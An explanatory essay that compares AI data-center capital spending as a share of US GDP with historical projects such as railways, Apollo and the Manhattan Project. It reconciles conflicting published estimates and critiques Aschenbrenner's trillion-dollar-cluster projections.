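# AI capital spending as a share of GDP compared with historical megaprojects

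## How a share of GDP is measured, and how much AI spending takes

AI models run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips, the cabling that links them and the equipment that powers and cools them. Five American companies pay for much of this construction, and forecasters expect them to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026. Because a sum that large is hard to judge on its own, economists, investors and journalists divide it by the economy's output and compare the result with the same ratio for the railroads, electrification, the interstate highways, the telecom networks of the 1990s, the Apollo moon program and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

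A share of GDP measures spending against the size of the economy at the time. Correcting for inflation accounts for changes in prices but not for economic growth, and the US economy has grown so much since 1870 that a project that would have strained it then might go almost unnoticed today. Some people use the comparison to ask whether the AI boom has outgrown its predecessors and will end as badly as several of them did. Others use it to argue that a rich country could afford much more. Both uses require percentages that measure the same thing, which they often don't. Recent figures for AI range from 0.8% to 3.5% of US GDP, mostly because they count different kinds of spending.

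### The basic terms

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It excludes salaries and electricity bills. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, uses the same one-year threshold in its handbook chapter on investment, *Private Fixed Investment* (2019). Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces in a period, and a share of GDP is spending in a period divided by GDP in that period. The hyperscalers are the largest data center operators, which here are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle.

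Gross investment is all capital spending, including spending that replaces worn-out assets. Net investment subtracts depreciation, the yearly loss of value through wear or obsolescence. The AI figures below are all gross, which makes the boom look larger than net figures would, especially because chips age within a few years.

Even when people agree on how much a project cost, they can express it as three different shares of GDP. Suppose a country with a steady GDP of $1,000 billion a year builds a canal over five years, spending $5 billion, $10 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. Its peak share, the share in the most expensive year, is 2%. Its average share over the five years is 1%. Its cumulative share, the total $50 billion divided by one year's GDP, is 5%. If GDP had grown to $1,250 billion by the final year, dividing by that year's GDP would cut the cumulative share to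 4%. AI figures are nearly always single-year shares, so the fair comparison is with a historical project's peak share, because comparing them with a cumulative share makes AI spending look too small.

### What counts as AI spending

Most published figures start from the capex that hyperscalers report to their shareholders every quarter, which is easy to add up. Reported capex includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Reported capex also leaves out some spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), points out that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers built by others, so their own capex may understate the total by a growing amount.

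The companies build all over the world, but their capital spending is usually divided by US GDP alone. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI investment both worldwide and in the United States. It starts with the consensus forecast of $794 billion for hyperscaler capex and subtracts what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, because it attributes nearly all the growth since then to AI. It then adds spending by other listed companies, private AI companies and companies abroad, leaving out leases where possible to avoid counting the same hardware twice. It divides the total between countries using the locations of announced projects, and arrives at about $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States. Using the $794 billion forecast as a measure of AI investment would therefore understate the worldwide total by about $200 billion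 and overstate the US total by about the same amount.

Counting only some of the physical assets can mislead just as badly. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) prices a 200-megawatt campus, which could house the linked chips used to train one AI model, at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Counting only the equipment would miss about a third of the cost, while counting only construction would miss most of it.

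National statistics record investment inside the United States regardless of who owns it, which is the right scope for a share of GDP, but they don't report AI separately. Data center buildings have their own series, but servers are counted with office laptops, and AI software is counted with all other software. The widest measure, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, adds data center construction, computers and all software investment, for a total of more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5% of GDP. Software made up over $750 billion of that.

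### Imported chips

Most AI servers are imported, chiefly from Taiwan and Mexico. BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2022) explains that the national accounts count an imported good as spending when someone buys it, then subtract it as an import, so that GDP contains only domestic production. A company that installs a $4 million server rack from Taiwan raises US investment by $4 million, raises imports by $4 million and leaves GDP unchanged. AI spending as a "share" of GDP is therefore a ratio of two totals rather than a portion of US production, because the spending includes imports.

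The columnist Justin Fox described this differently in an October 2025 article on Advisor Perspectives, in which he tried to reconcile two series. Jens Nordvig of the research firm Exante Data estimated that AI data center spending had risen by 1% of GDP between 2023 and 2025, but official investment in information technology had risen by only 0.4% of GDP. Fox suggested that the main reason for the gap was that the BEA's domestic investment numbers exclude imported technology, net imports of which had risen by almost half a percent of GDP.

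The definitions in the BEA's chapter contradict this. They count equipment that businesses buy for use in the country as investment, whether it was made in the US or abroad. Fox was right that the accounts subtract net imports from GDP, but they do so in a separate line that does not affect investment. Adding the imports to the investment figure would count the same servers twice.

Something else must explain the gap. Fox also mentioned that AI may have displaced other technology purchases, which seems plausible. Nordvig worked from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose customers also build outside the United States. The official series may also understate spending. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that statisticians may misclassify AI servers as inputs that companies use up in production. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025)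 add in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* that the equipment series omits machines that companies assemble in-house from parts. How much each of these matters is unclear.

### Share of GDP and contribution to growth

Headlines often confuse the share of GDP with the contribution to GDP growth. The share measures the level of spending, while the contribution measures the change in spending from the last period to this one, divided by last period's GDP. When spending on the invented canal doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, the increase contributes one percentage point to that year's growth. If spending then stays at $20 billion, the share remains 2% but the contribution drops to zero.

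Spending that makes up a small share of GDP can account for most of its growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth, as AI Data Analytics Network reported. Without AI, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors, which might have made up about half of the loss, so Furman did not conclude that the economy would have stood still.

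The 92% figure also counts investment before imports are subtracted. When Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, subtracted them, technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution after imports was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it made up around a fifth of all growth over the nine months. The pattern has persisted. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton found that AI investment made a big contribution in the third quarter of 2026, but a more modest one after subtracting imports.

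A comparison of how much money each project takes should include imports, because a company has to pay for a Taiwanese chip just as it pays for an American one.

### Epoch AI's estimate from official statistics

The research organization Epoch AI has built a measure that avoids several of these problems. It counts only private investment inside the United States and tries to isolate the part due to AI. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, sets out the method, which has four steps:

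1. Take the BEA's figures for investment in computers and peripheral equipment, extend the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP to the present, and attribute everything above that trend to AI.
2. Add spending on data center construction, which the Census Bureau surveys every month.
3. Add networking equipment. No official series isolates it, so Epoch starts from the revenue of Arista, a maker of network switches. Arista's share of the world market for data center Ethernet switches (19% in the third quarter of 2025) implies a market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch assigns 70% of that to the United States and adds an estimate for InfiniBand, a rival networking technology that Nvidia sells.
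4. Divide the total by GDP, with no adjustment of either figure for inflation.

The estimate depends mostly on the first step. If businesses had bought unusually many laptops, the method would count them as AI spending, and if they had cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, it would miss some AI spending. But Epoch checked that the computer series has closely tracked AI chip imports and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

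In the first quarter of 2026, the latest available, the AI part was about 0.8% of GDP. Computing infrastructure as a whole was about 1.5%, compared with an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. The summary on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives 1.4%. Brandsaas and colleagues used a similar trend method and then forecast from a database of construction plans. They expected the annual rate of data center investment to rise from $180 billion (roughly 0.6% of GDP) at the end of 2025 to $370 billion (roughly 1.2%) by the second quarter of 2026. Epoch's 0.8% for the first quarter is between those two percentages.

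### The figures by year

The five hyperscalers together spent about $97 billion in 2020, by Van Nieuwerburgh's count, or a little under 0.5% of that year's GDP. The longest series of shares comes from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok divides hyperscaler capital spending by US GDP and adds the consensus forecast, which stays near 3% from 2027 to 2029.

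| Estimate | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Slok | All hyperscaler capex | 0.3% (2019), 0.6% (2023), 1.4% (2025), 3.1% (2027, forecast) |
| Nordvig, reported by Fox | AI data centers, estimated from Nvidia's revenue | 0.3% (2023), 0.8% (2024), 1.3% (2025) |
| Juniewicz | AI part of private investment in the US | 0.8% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment in the US | 1.8% (2026), 2.5% (2027), 2.8% (2028), all forecasts |

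In 2023 Nordvig's figure was half of Slok's, which makes sense because Nordvig counts only AI spending and Slok counts all of the hyperscalers' capex. By 2025 the two figures were nearly equal. That fits Goldman's assumption that AI accounts for nearly all the growth in capex, though Nordvig's estimate also includes companies outside Slok's group.

The gap between Epoch's 0.8% and Goldman's 1.8% is harder to explain. Timing explains some of it. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and over $210 billion in the third, so a first-quarter figure is well below current spending. Epoch's three categories also leave out power plants. If the official statistics do miss servers that companies assemble themselves, that would also make Epoch's figure too low. Yet Goldman ran a cross-check on government data and still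 got just under $600 billion for the United States.

### The 2026 figure, worked through

Goldman's US figures of $581 billion and 1.8% imply a GDP of about $32 trillion. The $800 billion that the five hyperscalers are expected to spend is 2.5% of that.

A second estimate also starts from $800 billion but reaches a lower percentage. The research firm TS Lombard put AI and data center investment in the United States at about 2% of GDP for 2026, as reported by Roeloffs (2026) in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. TS Lombard's $800 billion is a forecast of worldwide spending on the sector, and the firm assigns a little over 80% of it, or about $640 billion, to the United States. That is 2% of a $32 trillion GDP. Goldman expects more spending worldwide but places only 58% of it in the United States, which gives a similar figure of 1.8%. Something near 2% is therefore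 a reasonable figure for investment within the United States in 2026, while the 2.5% figure covers what five American companies spend worldwide.

The latest company results are consistent with these totals. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Their combined spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Four quarters at that rate would total $840 billion, or 2.6% of GDP, not counting Oracle. The four companies' guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion, slightly less than in July, partly because Microsoft lowered its figure to about $170 billion. Microsoft said that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

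The companies have indicated the direction of their 2027 spending but given no dollar figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend $1 trillion, which would be about 3% of GDP and close to the consensus that Slok reports. Goldman's stock strategists think the consensus for 2027 is too low. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending in the United States alone will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

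## How large the historical projects were

In their most expensive years, the projects that people compare with AI took between 0.4% and about 7% of GDP. Railroads took a far larger share than the atomic bomb did. But published figures for the same project often differ by a factor of two, because sources count different spending or confuse peak, average and cumulative shares.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

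*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, is the best source for the two government programs. It puts spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of GDP each in their peak years.

The Manhattan Project cost the US government $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. Its spending peaked in fiscal 1946, which began in July 1945. GDP was then about $225 billion, so a peak-year share of 0.4% would be roughly $0.9 billion, or 40% of the project's total cost. Apollo cost $19.4 billion between fiscal 1960 and 1973. In fiscal 1966, its peak year, it took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. That was about 0.4% of GDP, which was roughly $800 billion. Dividing the program's total cost by the same GDP gives 2.4%, six times as much. Both budgets include salaries and running costs, so capital spending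 alone was lower.

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz published a widely copied table with higher figures, 0.9% for the Manhattan Project and 0.7% for Apollo. The Manhattan figure is a cumulative share, although Tunguz describes every entry as peak single-year spending. The table lists the project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, which is nearly the cost of the entire project. The true peak was less than half of 0.9%.

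Tunguz's Apollo figure of $59 billion in 2025 dollars is about $6 billion in 1966 dollars, twice what Stine counts for Apollo. NASA's total outlays in fiscal 1966 were about $5.9 billion, so Tunguz probably used the whole agency's spending. (Stine's figure for NASA is lower, at $4.5 billion, apparently because it leaves out some of the agency's budget.) For both programs, 0.4% of GDP is the better figure.

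Tunguz also ranks the two world wars and the New Deal, and puts the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP. Much of the spending in this group went to soldiers, munitions and relief work, so these entries are weak evidence of how much an economy can invest in buildings and machines.

### The interstate highways

The March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper gives interstate spending as an average of 1.6% of GDP from 1956 to 1973, without citing a source, and Tunguz gives 2.0% for 1964. Both figures are too high for the Interstate System alone.

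US GDP from 1956 to 1973 adds up to about $14 trillion, so an average of 1.6% would mean spending roughly $230 billion on the Interstate Highway System. The Federal Highway Administration's final estimate of the system's cost, in 1991, was $128.9 billion. Even if the government had spent all of that by 1973, which it had not, the average would have been 0.9%. Tunguz's figure of 2.0% for 1964 implies spending nearly $14 billion that year, more than a tenth of the final estimate. When Congress approved the system in 1956, it authorized $25 billion over thirteen years, or about $2 billion a year.

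Both percentages must therefore cover all highway spending, including state roads and city streets, and Tunguz's may also include maintenance. The Interstate System alone probably took less than half a percent of GDP in a typical year. The larger figures are useful for measuring total road spending, but a comparison with the interstates should use the smaller one. The choice matters because AI investment, at about 2% of GDP, is roughly equal to all highway spending but at least four times spending on the Interstate System.

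### American railroads

Private investors, many of them European, paid for most of the American railroads, with help from government land grants. The usual source for the railroads' capital spending is a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer, *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities*. In the Advisor Perspectives article, Fox divided Ulmer's figures by GDP estimates from the website MeasuringWorth. Railroad capital spending averaged 2.4% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. It neared 6% early in that period and fell to 0.3% in the long depression after the panic of 1893.

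The 2.4% average and the 6% peak are both sound readings of the same series. Tunguz uses the peak, 6.0% for 1870. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, in *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026), puts the boom of the 1870s at 2% to 3% of GDP, which is closer to the average. In an economy of $32 trillion, 2.4% would be about $770 billion a year and 6% would be $1.9 trillion. Writers can therefore use the average to argue that AI has already caught up with the railroads, or the peak to argue that it has a long way to go.

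The average also depends on what counts as railroad investment. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives 2.4% for 1865 to 1890, but the later version gives 2.24% for 1870 to 1890, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. This omission is serious because the AI figure it is compared with includes chips.

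All of these percentages depend on uncertain estimates of GDP. Official US accounts begin in 1929, so economists reconstruct earlier output from the census, taken every ten years, and from scattered records of production and prices. They interpolate many of the years between censuses. If true GDP was 15% higher than the estimates, the 6% peak would drop to 5.2% and the 2.4% average to 2.1%. The peak is less reliable than the average because an error in one year's GDP affects it fully, while single-year errors partly cancel out over two decades.

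Errors in the GDP estimates could not account for the claim that American railroads took 20% of GDP. Ulmer's peak is under 6%, so GDP would have to have been less than a third of the accepted estimates. A forum commenter, tripletao, looked for the source of the claim and found only a William & Mary working paper with much lower figures: 2.49% of GDP in the 1830s, 2.51% in the 1840s and 2.93% in the 1850s, with 4.31% for the years 1848 to 1854.

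From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* similarly suggests that railways absorbed much of private investment, possibly 10% to 20% of GDP at their height. It cites no source and switches from a share of investment to a share of GDP. The figure may come from confusing the two. Investment is only a fraction of GDP, so an industry could easily take 20% of investment while taking 4% or 5% of GDP. The figure may also come from a cumulative total for Britain, where 20% is about right.

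### British railways

Britain had three railway manias, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, all paid for by private shareholders and lenders. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has studied them in detail. Figures for the spending range from 2% to 40% of GDP, mostly because some are yearly shares and others are cumulative.

According to *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010), investment from the first British railway mania peaked at about 2% of GDP a year in 1838 and 1839, and was at least 1% in every year from 1837 to 1843. At the height of the excitement, a few years before that peak, investors had pledged more than 8% of GDP, and they eventually spent about twice that amount.

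The pledge and the spending differ so much because of how the shares worked. A buyer of a £50 share in the London and Southampton Railway put down £2 and owed the rest in installments as construction went on. The line then ran over budget and added a branch, and the company issued new shares to cover the cost. An investor who took up every offer had paid £95.50 per original share by the end of 1843. The 8% was thus a commitment, more like an announced data center budget than capital spending.

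*The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) puts total investment in each of the two later manias at 15 to 20% of GDP. Official statistics in the paper support the top of that range for the 1860s. The capital of British railways, counting shares and debt, rose from £348 million in 1860 to £530 million in 1870. That increase of £182 million is 20% of Odlyzko's mid-1860s GDP figure of about £900 million, or an average of 2% a year over the decade.

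The figures for the 1840s are harder to reconcile. Writers usually put the peak at about 7% of GDP in 1847, and a figure of 40% circulates for 1841 to 1850 as a whole. Dividing British railway capital in 1850, £240 million, by that year's GDP of roughly £600 million gives the same 40%. But the £240 million is all the money invested in railways up to 1850, including the lines of the 1830s. Odlyzko says the 1840s mania was about twice as large in money as the first one, which would limit it to around £160 million, or 27% of GDP. That is still above 15 to 20%. Some of the remaining difference may be ordinary extensions that Odlyzko does not count as part of the mania, but the sources don't settle this.

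The 1847 peak fits these totals, since seven percent of £600 million is £42 million, a plausible amount for the busiest year of a boom that cost £100 million or more. The seven percent figure is approximate because British GDP in the 1840s is as uncertain as American GDP in the 1870s. Odlyzko calls the estimates of total British investment in this period "educated guesses" but considers the railway statistics fairly reliable.

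### Electrification and telecom

Spending on electrification averaged 1.1% of US GDP from 1905 to 1925, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, and private utilities did most of it. The draft doesn't specify whether the figure includes the motors that factories bought or the wiring of homes. If it excludes them, the full total would be higher, perhaps by a lot, because power stations were of little use without motors and wiring.

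For the telecom boom, the same draft gives an average of 0.8% of GDP from 1996 to 2003. The later version raises it to 1.10% for the same years, according to EconoTimes. Tunguz puts the peak at 1.2% in 2000, while the analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom Fox quotes, puts it at 1%. Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.10% average is higher than Kedrosky's peak, so they must be counting different things.

Investment in all information processing equipment and software was much larger in the same period, reaching 4.6% of GDP in the last quarter of 2000, according to Fox. This includes the telecom companies' equipment and the computers and software that every other business was buying.

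At about 2% of GDP in 2026, AI spending is well above the telecom peak of 1.2% but less than half of the 4.6% given by the wider measure. Fox preferred the wider measure and concluded in October 2025 that AI was not yet the force that technology and telecom had been in the late 1990s. Tunguz used the narrow measure and ranked AI above telecom, relying partly on a 1.6% estimate for AI in 2024 that is double Nordvig's.

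Neither comparison is quite fair. Telecom spending leaves out most of the servers that internet companies bought in the 1990s, while AI spending consists largely of servers. The 4.6% figure is too broad because it includes accounting software and office PCs that businesses would have bought without any boom. Measured the same way, technology investment was 4.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, just under the old record, so AI had brought it back to about its 2000 level. A better test would apply Epoch AI's method to the 1990s and count only the spending above the earlier trend. Fox's charts suggest that this figure would be large, since technology spending rose much more in that decade than it had in the AI boom by mid-2025.

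### The figures together

The table gives the most useful figures for each project. The interstate rows cover all highway spending.

| Project | Dates | Who paid | Share of GDP | Kind of share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US government | 0.4% | Peak (fiscal 1946) | Stine |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | US government | 0.4% | Peak (fiscal 1966) | Stine |
| Interstates and other highways | 1956–1973 | Federal, state and local governments | 1.6% | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft |
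| Interstates and other highways | 1964 | Federal, state and local governments | 2.0% | Single year | Tunguz |
| US railroads | 1870s and 1880s | Private investors | 2.4% | Average | Ulmer's data, from Fox |
| US railroads | Early 1870s | Private investors | Nearly 6% | Peak | Ulmer's data, from Fox |
| British railways, first mania | 1838 and 1839 | Private investors | About 2% | Peak | Odlyzko |
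| British railways, second mania | 1847 | Private investors | About 7% | Peak | Commonly quoted, approximate |
| British railways, second mania | 1840s | Private investors | 15–20% | Cumulative | Odlyzko |
| British railways, third mania | 1860s | Private investors | 15–20% | Cumulative | Odlyzko |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | Mostly private utilities | 1.1% | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft |
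| Telecom | 1996–2003 | Private companies | 0.8% or 1.1% | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft; EconoTimes |
| Telecom | 2000 | Private companies | 1.2% | Peak | Tunguz |
| All information equipment and software | Late 2000 | Private companies | 4.6% | Peak (one quarter) | Fox |

### Van Nieuwerburgh's projection

The most prominent recent comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 draft for Brookings, concludes that AI investment will surpass all the American infrastructure booms. It projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. News reports repeated the conclusion, including Schneider (2026), *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

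The projection scales up Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a 200-megawatt campus, which works out to $41 billion per gigawatt. It assumes that about 183 gigawatts of planned data centers open by 2032, another 117 open later, and 227, more than 40% of the planned capacity, are never finished. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 gigawatts cost about $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion is spent before the end of 2032 on data centers that open afterwards.

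The March draft's projection was 2.8% of GDP. It multiplied the same cost per gigawatt as the September draft by 200 gigawatts to get $8.2 trillion, spread the total over eight years and assumed that GDP would grow by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The September figure is higher only because it includes spending on data centers that will still be unfinished in 2032. Without that spending, it would be about 2.6%.

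*By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gave a third estimate in October, of $9 trillion and 3.22%. The paper had come out two days earlier as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Van Nieuwerburgh, so a revision may explain the difference, but EconoTimes was still reporting 3.63% in November.

All of these projections are above the railroads' average of 2.24% or 2.4% but below their peak of nearly 6%. A Columbia Business School article about the March draft wrongly described AI's 2.8% average as larger than the railroad boom at its peak. The railroad average also covers two decades, including slumps as well as booms, while the AI average covers eight years of projected growth. The railroads' best eight years would average more than 2.4%. EconoTimes reported that Van Nieuwerburgh has acknowledged that the historical figures were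 compiled on different bases.

More fundamentally, the railroad figures record money that investors spent, while most of the $10.3 trillion is a forecast. Nordvig estimates that AI investment in the United States was around 1.3% of GDP in 2025, and it is about 2% in 2026. For the eight years to average 3.63%, the remaining six would have to average about 4.3%. Goldman Sachs expects 2.8% in 2028.

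## The argument that trillion-dollar clusters are feasible

Well before the current boom, forecasters used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate how far budgets could grow for training runs, the months-long computations that produce AI models. The cost of the largest runs was rising so fast that it had to hit a limit, and the biggest projects governments had paid for seemed a reasonable guide to that limit.

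### Two earlier forecasts

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) started from an OpenAI finding that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. The price of computation was falling much more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that the largest experiment so far, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million, and assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on a single experiment. On this trend, costs would reach the government's limit in five to six years, and the $20 billion limit Carey set for private companies about a year earlier.

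The 1% came from the Manhattan Project. Carey calls it peak spending, but it is a cumulative share, calculated in the passage quoted in the footnote by dividing the project's three-year cost of $2 billion by GDP in 1945. Using the true peak of 0.4% would lower the limit from $200 billion to $80 billion. This would hardly change the forecast, because the trend is so steep that it would have reached the lower limit only about half a year before the higher one.

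Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also assumed in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive that a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra put the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years and Apollo at about 3.6% over its four peak years. Hadshar quotes this reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

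Cotra correctly labeled the figures for the Manhattan Project (1.7% of GDP) and four years of Apollo (3.6%) as cumulative, but both are too high. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion is 1.7% of GDP only if GDP was about $130 billion, as it was in 1941, before most of the work began. Stine's total for all fourteen years of Apollo is 2.4% of 1966 GDP, so four of those years can't have taken 3.6%. Even Cotra's figures average only 0.3% and 0.9% a year, which makes 1% a generous limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* nevertheless follows Cotra in treating 1% of US GDP, or $233 billion in 2021, as an important threshold.

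The limit played little part in Cotra's near-term forecast, which relied on how much cash technology companies had and could borrow. She predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges that Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend was pretty close. Forecasters who ignored what companies could spend did worse. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the actual cost had passed that by 2023. Forecasters with low estimates mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while those with high estimates used company budgets and past megaprojects.

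### Aschenbrenner's two projections

Carey and Cotra used past projects to estimate where AI spending would have to stop, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used them to argue that it could go much further. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, forecasts the cost of the largest training cluster and total world AI investment for each year.

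| Year | Largest cluster: cost | Largest cluster: power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | |
| 2024 | Billions | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2027 | | | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

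The computing power of the largest cluster grows about threefold a year, in line with the past trend, while total investment roughly doubles each year. Total investment is much larger than spending on the largest cluster because several companies are building clusters and need many of their chips to run finished models for customers. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), so his timeline doesn't depend on a trillion-dollar cluster.

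The cost and power figures for the 2030 cluster are inconsistent with each other. The 2022 cluster costs $50 billion per gigawatt, not far from Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion, but the 2030 cluster costs only $10 billion per gigawatt. The cost per gigawatt falls because Aschenbrenner assumes that a dollar buys about 35% more computing power each year, while the electricity needed for a given amount of computing power stays at one kilowatt for the equivalent of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip when he was writing. At $41 billion per gigawatt, a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $4 trillion, or an eighth of US GDP in 2026.

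Aschenbrenner's estimate of the electricity is probably wrong. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and their totals for 2027 imply about 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. On these figures, the 100 million H100-equivalents Aschenbrenner has in mind would draw 27 gigawatts and cost $1.1 trillion, so a trillion dollars is a reasonable price for that much computing power.

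### The premises and the precedents

Aschenbrenner's argument has four premises. He states all but the second, which is implicit in his description of AI as a new general-purpose technology.

1. Economies have devoted similar shares of GDP to big building programs before.
2. Those programs resemble AI closely enough to be a guide.
3. Expected revenue, or national security if revenue falls short, will give someone a reason to pay.
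4. Companies can build the necessary power plants and chip factories in time.

He supports the first premise with a list of precedents, most of which he scales to today's US economy.

| Precedent | Size | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo | 0.4% of GDP in peak years | About $100 billion a year |
| Telecom, 1996–2001 | | Nearly $1 trillion in total |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | About 40% of GDP, cumulative | About $11 trillion over a decade |
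| China, all investment | Over 40% of GDP a year for two decades | $11 trillion a year |
| US borrowing in the Second World War | Over 60% of GDP | Over $17 trillion |

Situational Awareness includes the Manhattan Project, Apollo and telecom investment among its precedents for spending $1 trillion on AI in 2027, which would be about 3% of US GDP. All three were too small to show that spending on that scale is possible. The Manhattan Project and Apollo took less than a seventh of that share of GDP, and telecom investment was about $170 billion a year.

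China's investment and the wartime borrowing are large enough to be precedents for trillion-dollar clusters, but neither is directly comparable to AI capital spending. China's figure of 40% of GDP covers all investment, including housing, roads and factories, so the matching US figure is total investment, which is about a fifth of GDP. China's example does show that a country can invest far more if it consumes less. Wartime borrowing mostly paid for the fighting, and governments at war could ration goods and conscript workers.

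The remaining precedent, the railways, is large enough to support Aschenbrenner's projection for 2027. Railway investment probably peaked at about 7% of GDP in Britain and nearly 6% in America, about twice the share his projection requires. However, his figure of 40% of GDP for cumulative railway investment is too high. Odlyzko's estimate of 15–20% would be equivalent to $4–5.5 trillion over a decade rather than $11 trillion.

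### Beyond 2027

The precedents give much less support to the rest of the path. If the missing years follow the trend, investment from 2024 to 2030 totals about $16 trillion. That is more than even the inflated railway figure allows over ten years. About $12 trillion of the total falls in 2029 and 2030, and the $8 trillion for 2030 alone is more than a quarter of US GDP in 2024.

Aschenbrenner could reply that world investment should be compared with world GDP. His own 3% divides it by US GDP, which exaggerates the burden. World GDP was roughly $110 trillion in 2024, so $8 trillion would be about 7% of it. The whole world would then have to invest the same share of GDP that Britain put into railways in 1847, the busiest year of its railway mania. The spending would also be unevenly distributed. If the United States kept the 58% share that Goldman Sachs estimates for 2026, it would host $4.6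 trillion of investment in 2030. Even if US GDP grew by 5% a year until then, that would be 12% of it, twice the peak share of the American railroads.

His actual reply is in a footnote, where he suggests that more than $10 trillion a year could become plausible if AGI substantially raised economic growth. Fast-growing countries do invest a lot, but this argument makes the 2030 figure depend on AI having already transformed the economy by then, and railway precedents can't establish that it will have.

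### Whether the cases resemble AI, and who would pay

Britain's railways are a good comparison for total AI investment, since in both cases many private companies built at once in the hope of profit. They are a poor comparison for a single trillion-dollar cluster, which would be one project with one owner or, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a national consortium. The railways were many separate lines, and each could start earning fares when it opened.

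Apollo is a closer match, and it supports his argument better than he realizes. A cluster's price is a total, so it should be compared with Apollo's total cost, which was 2.4% of a year's GDP, or about $770 billion in today's economy. The United States has therefore paid for a project nearly as large, relative to its economy, as a trillion-dollar cluster, although the government paid for it and the spending took fourteen years.

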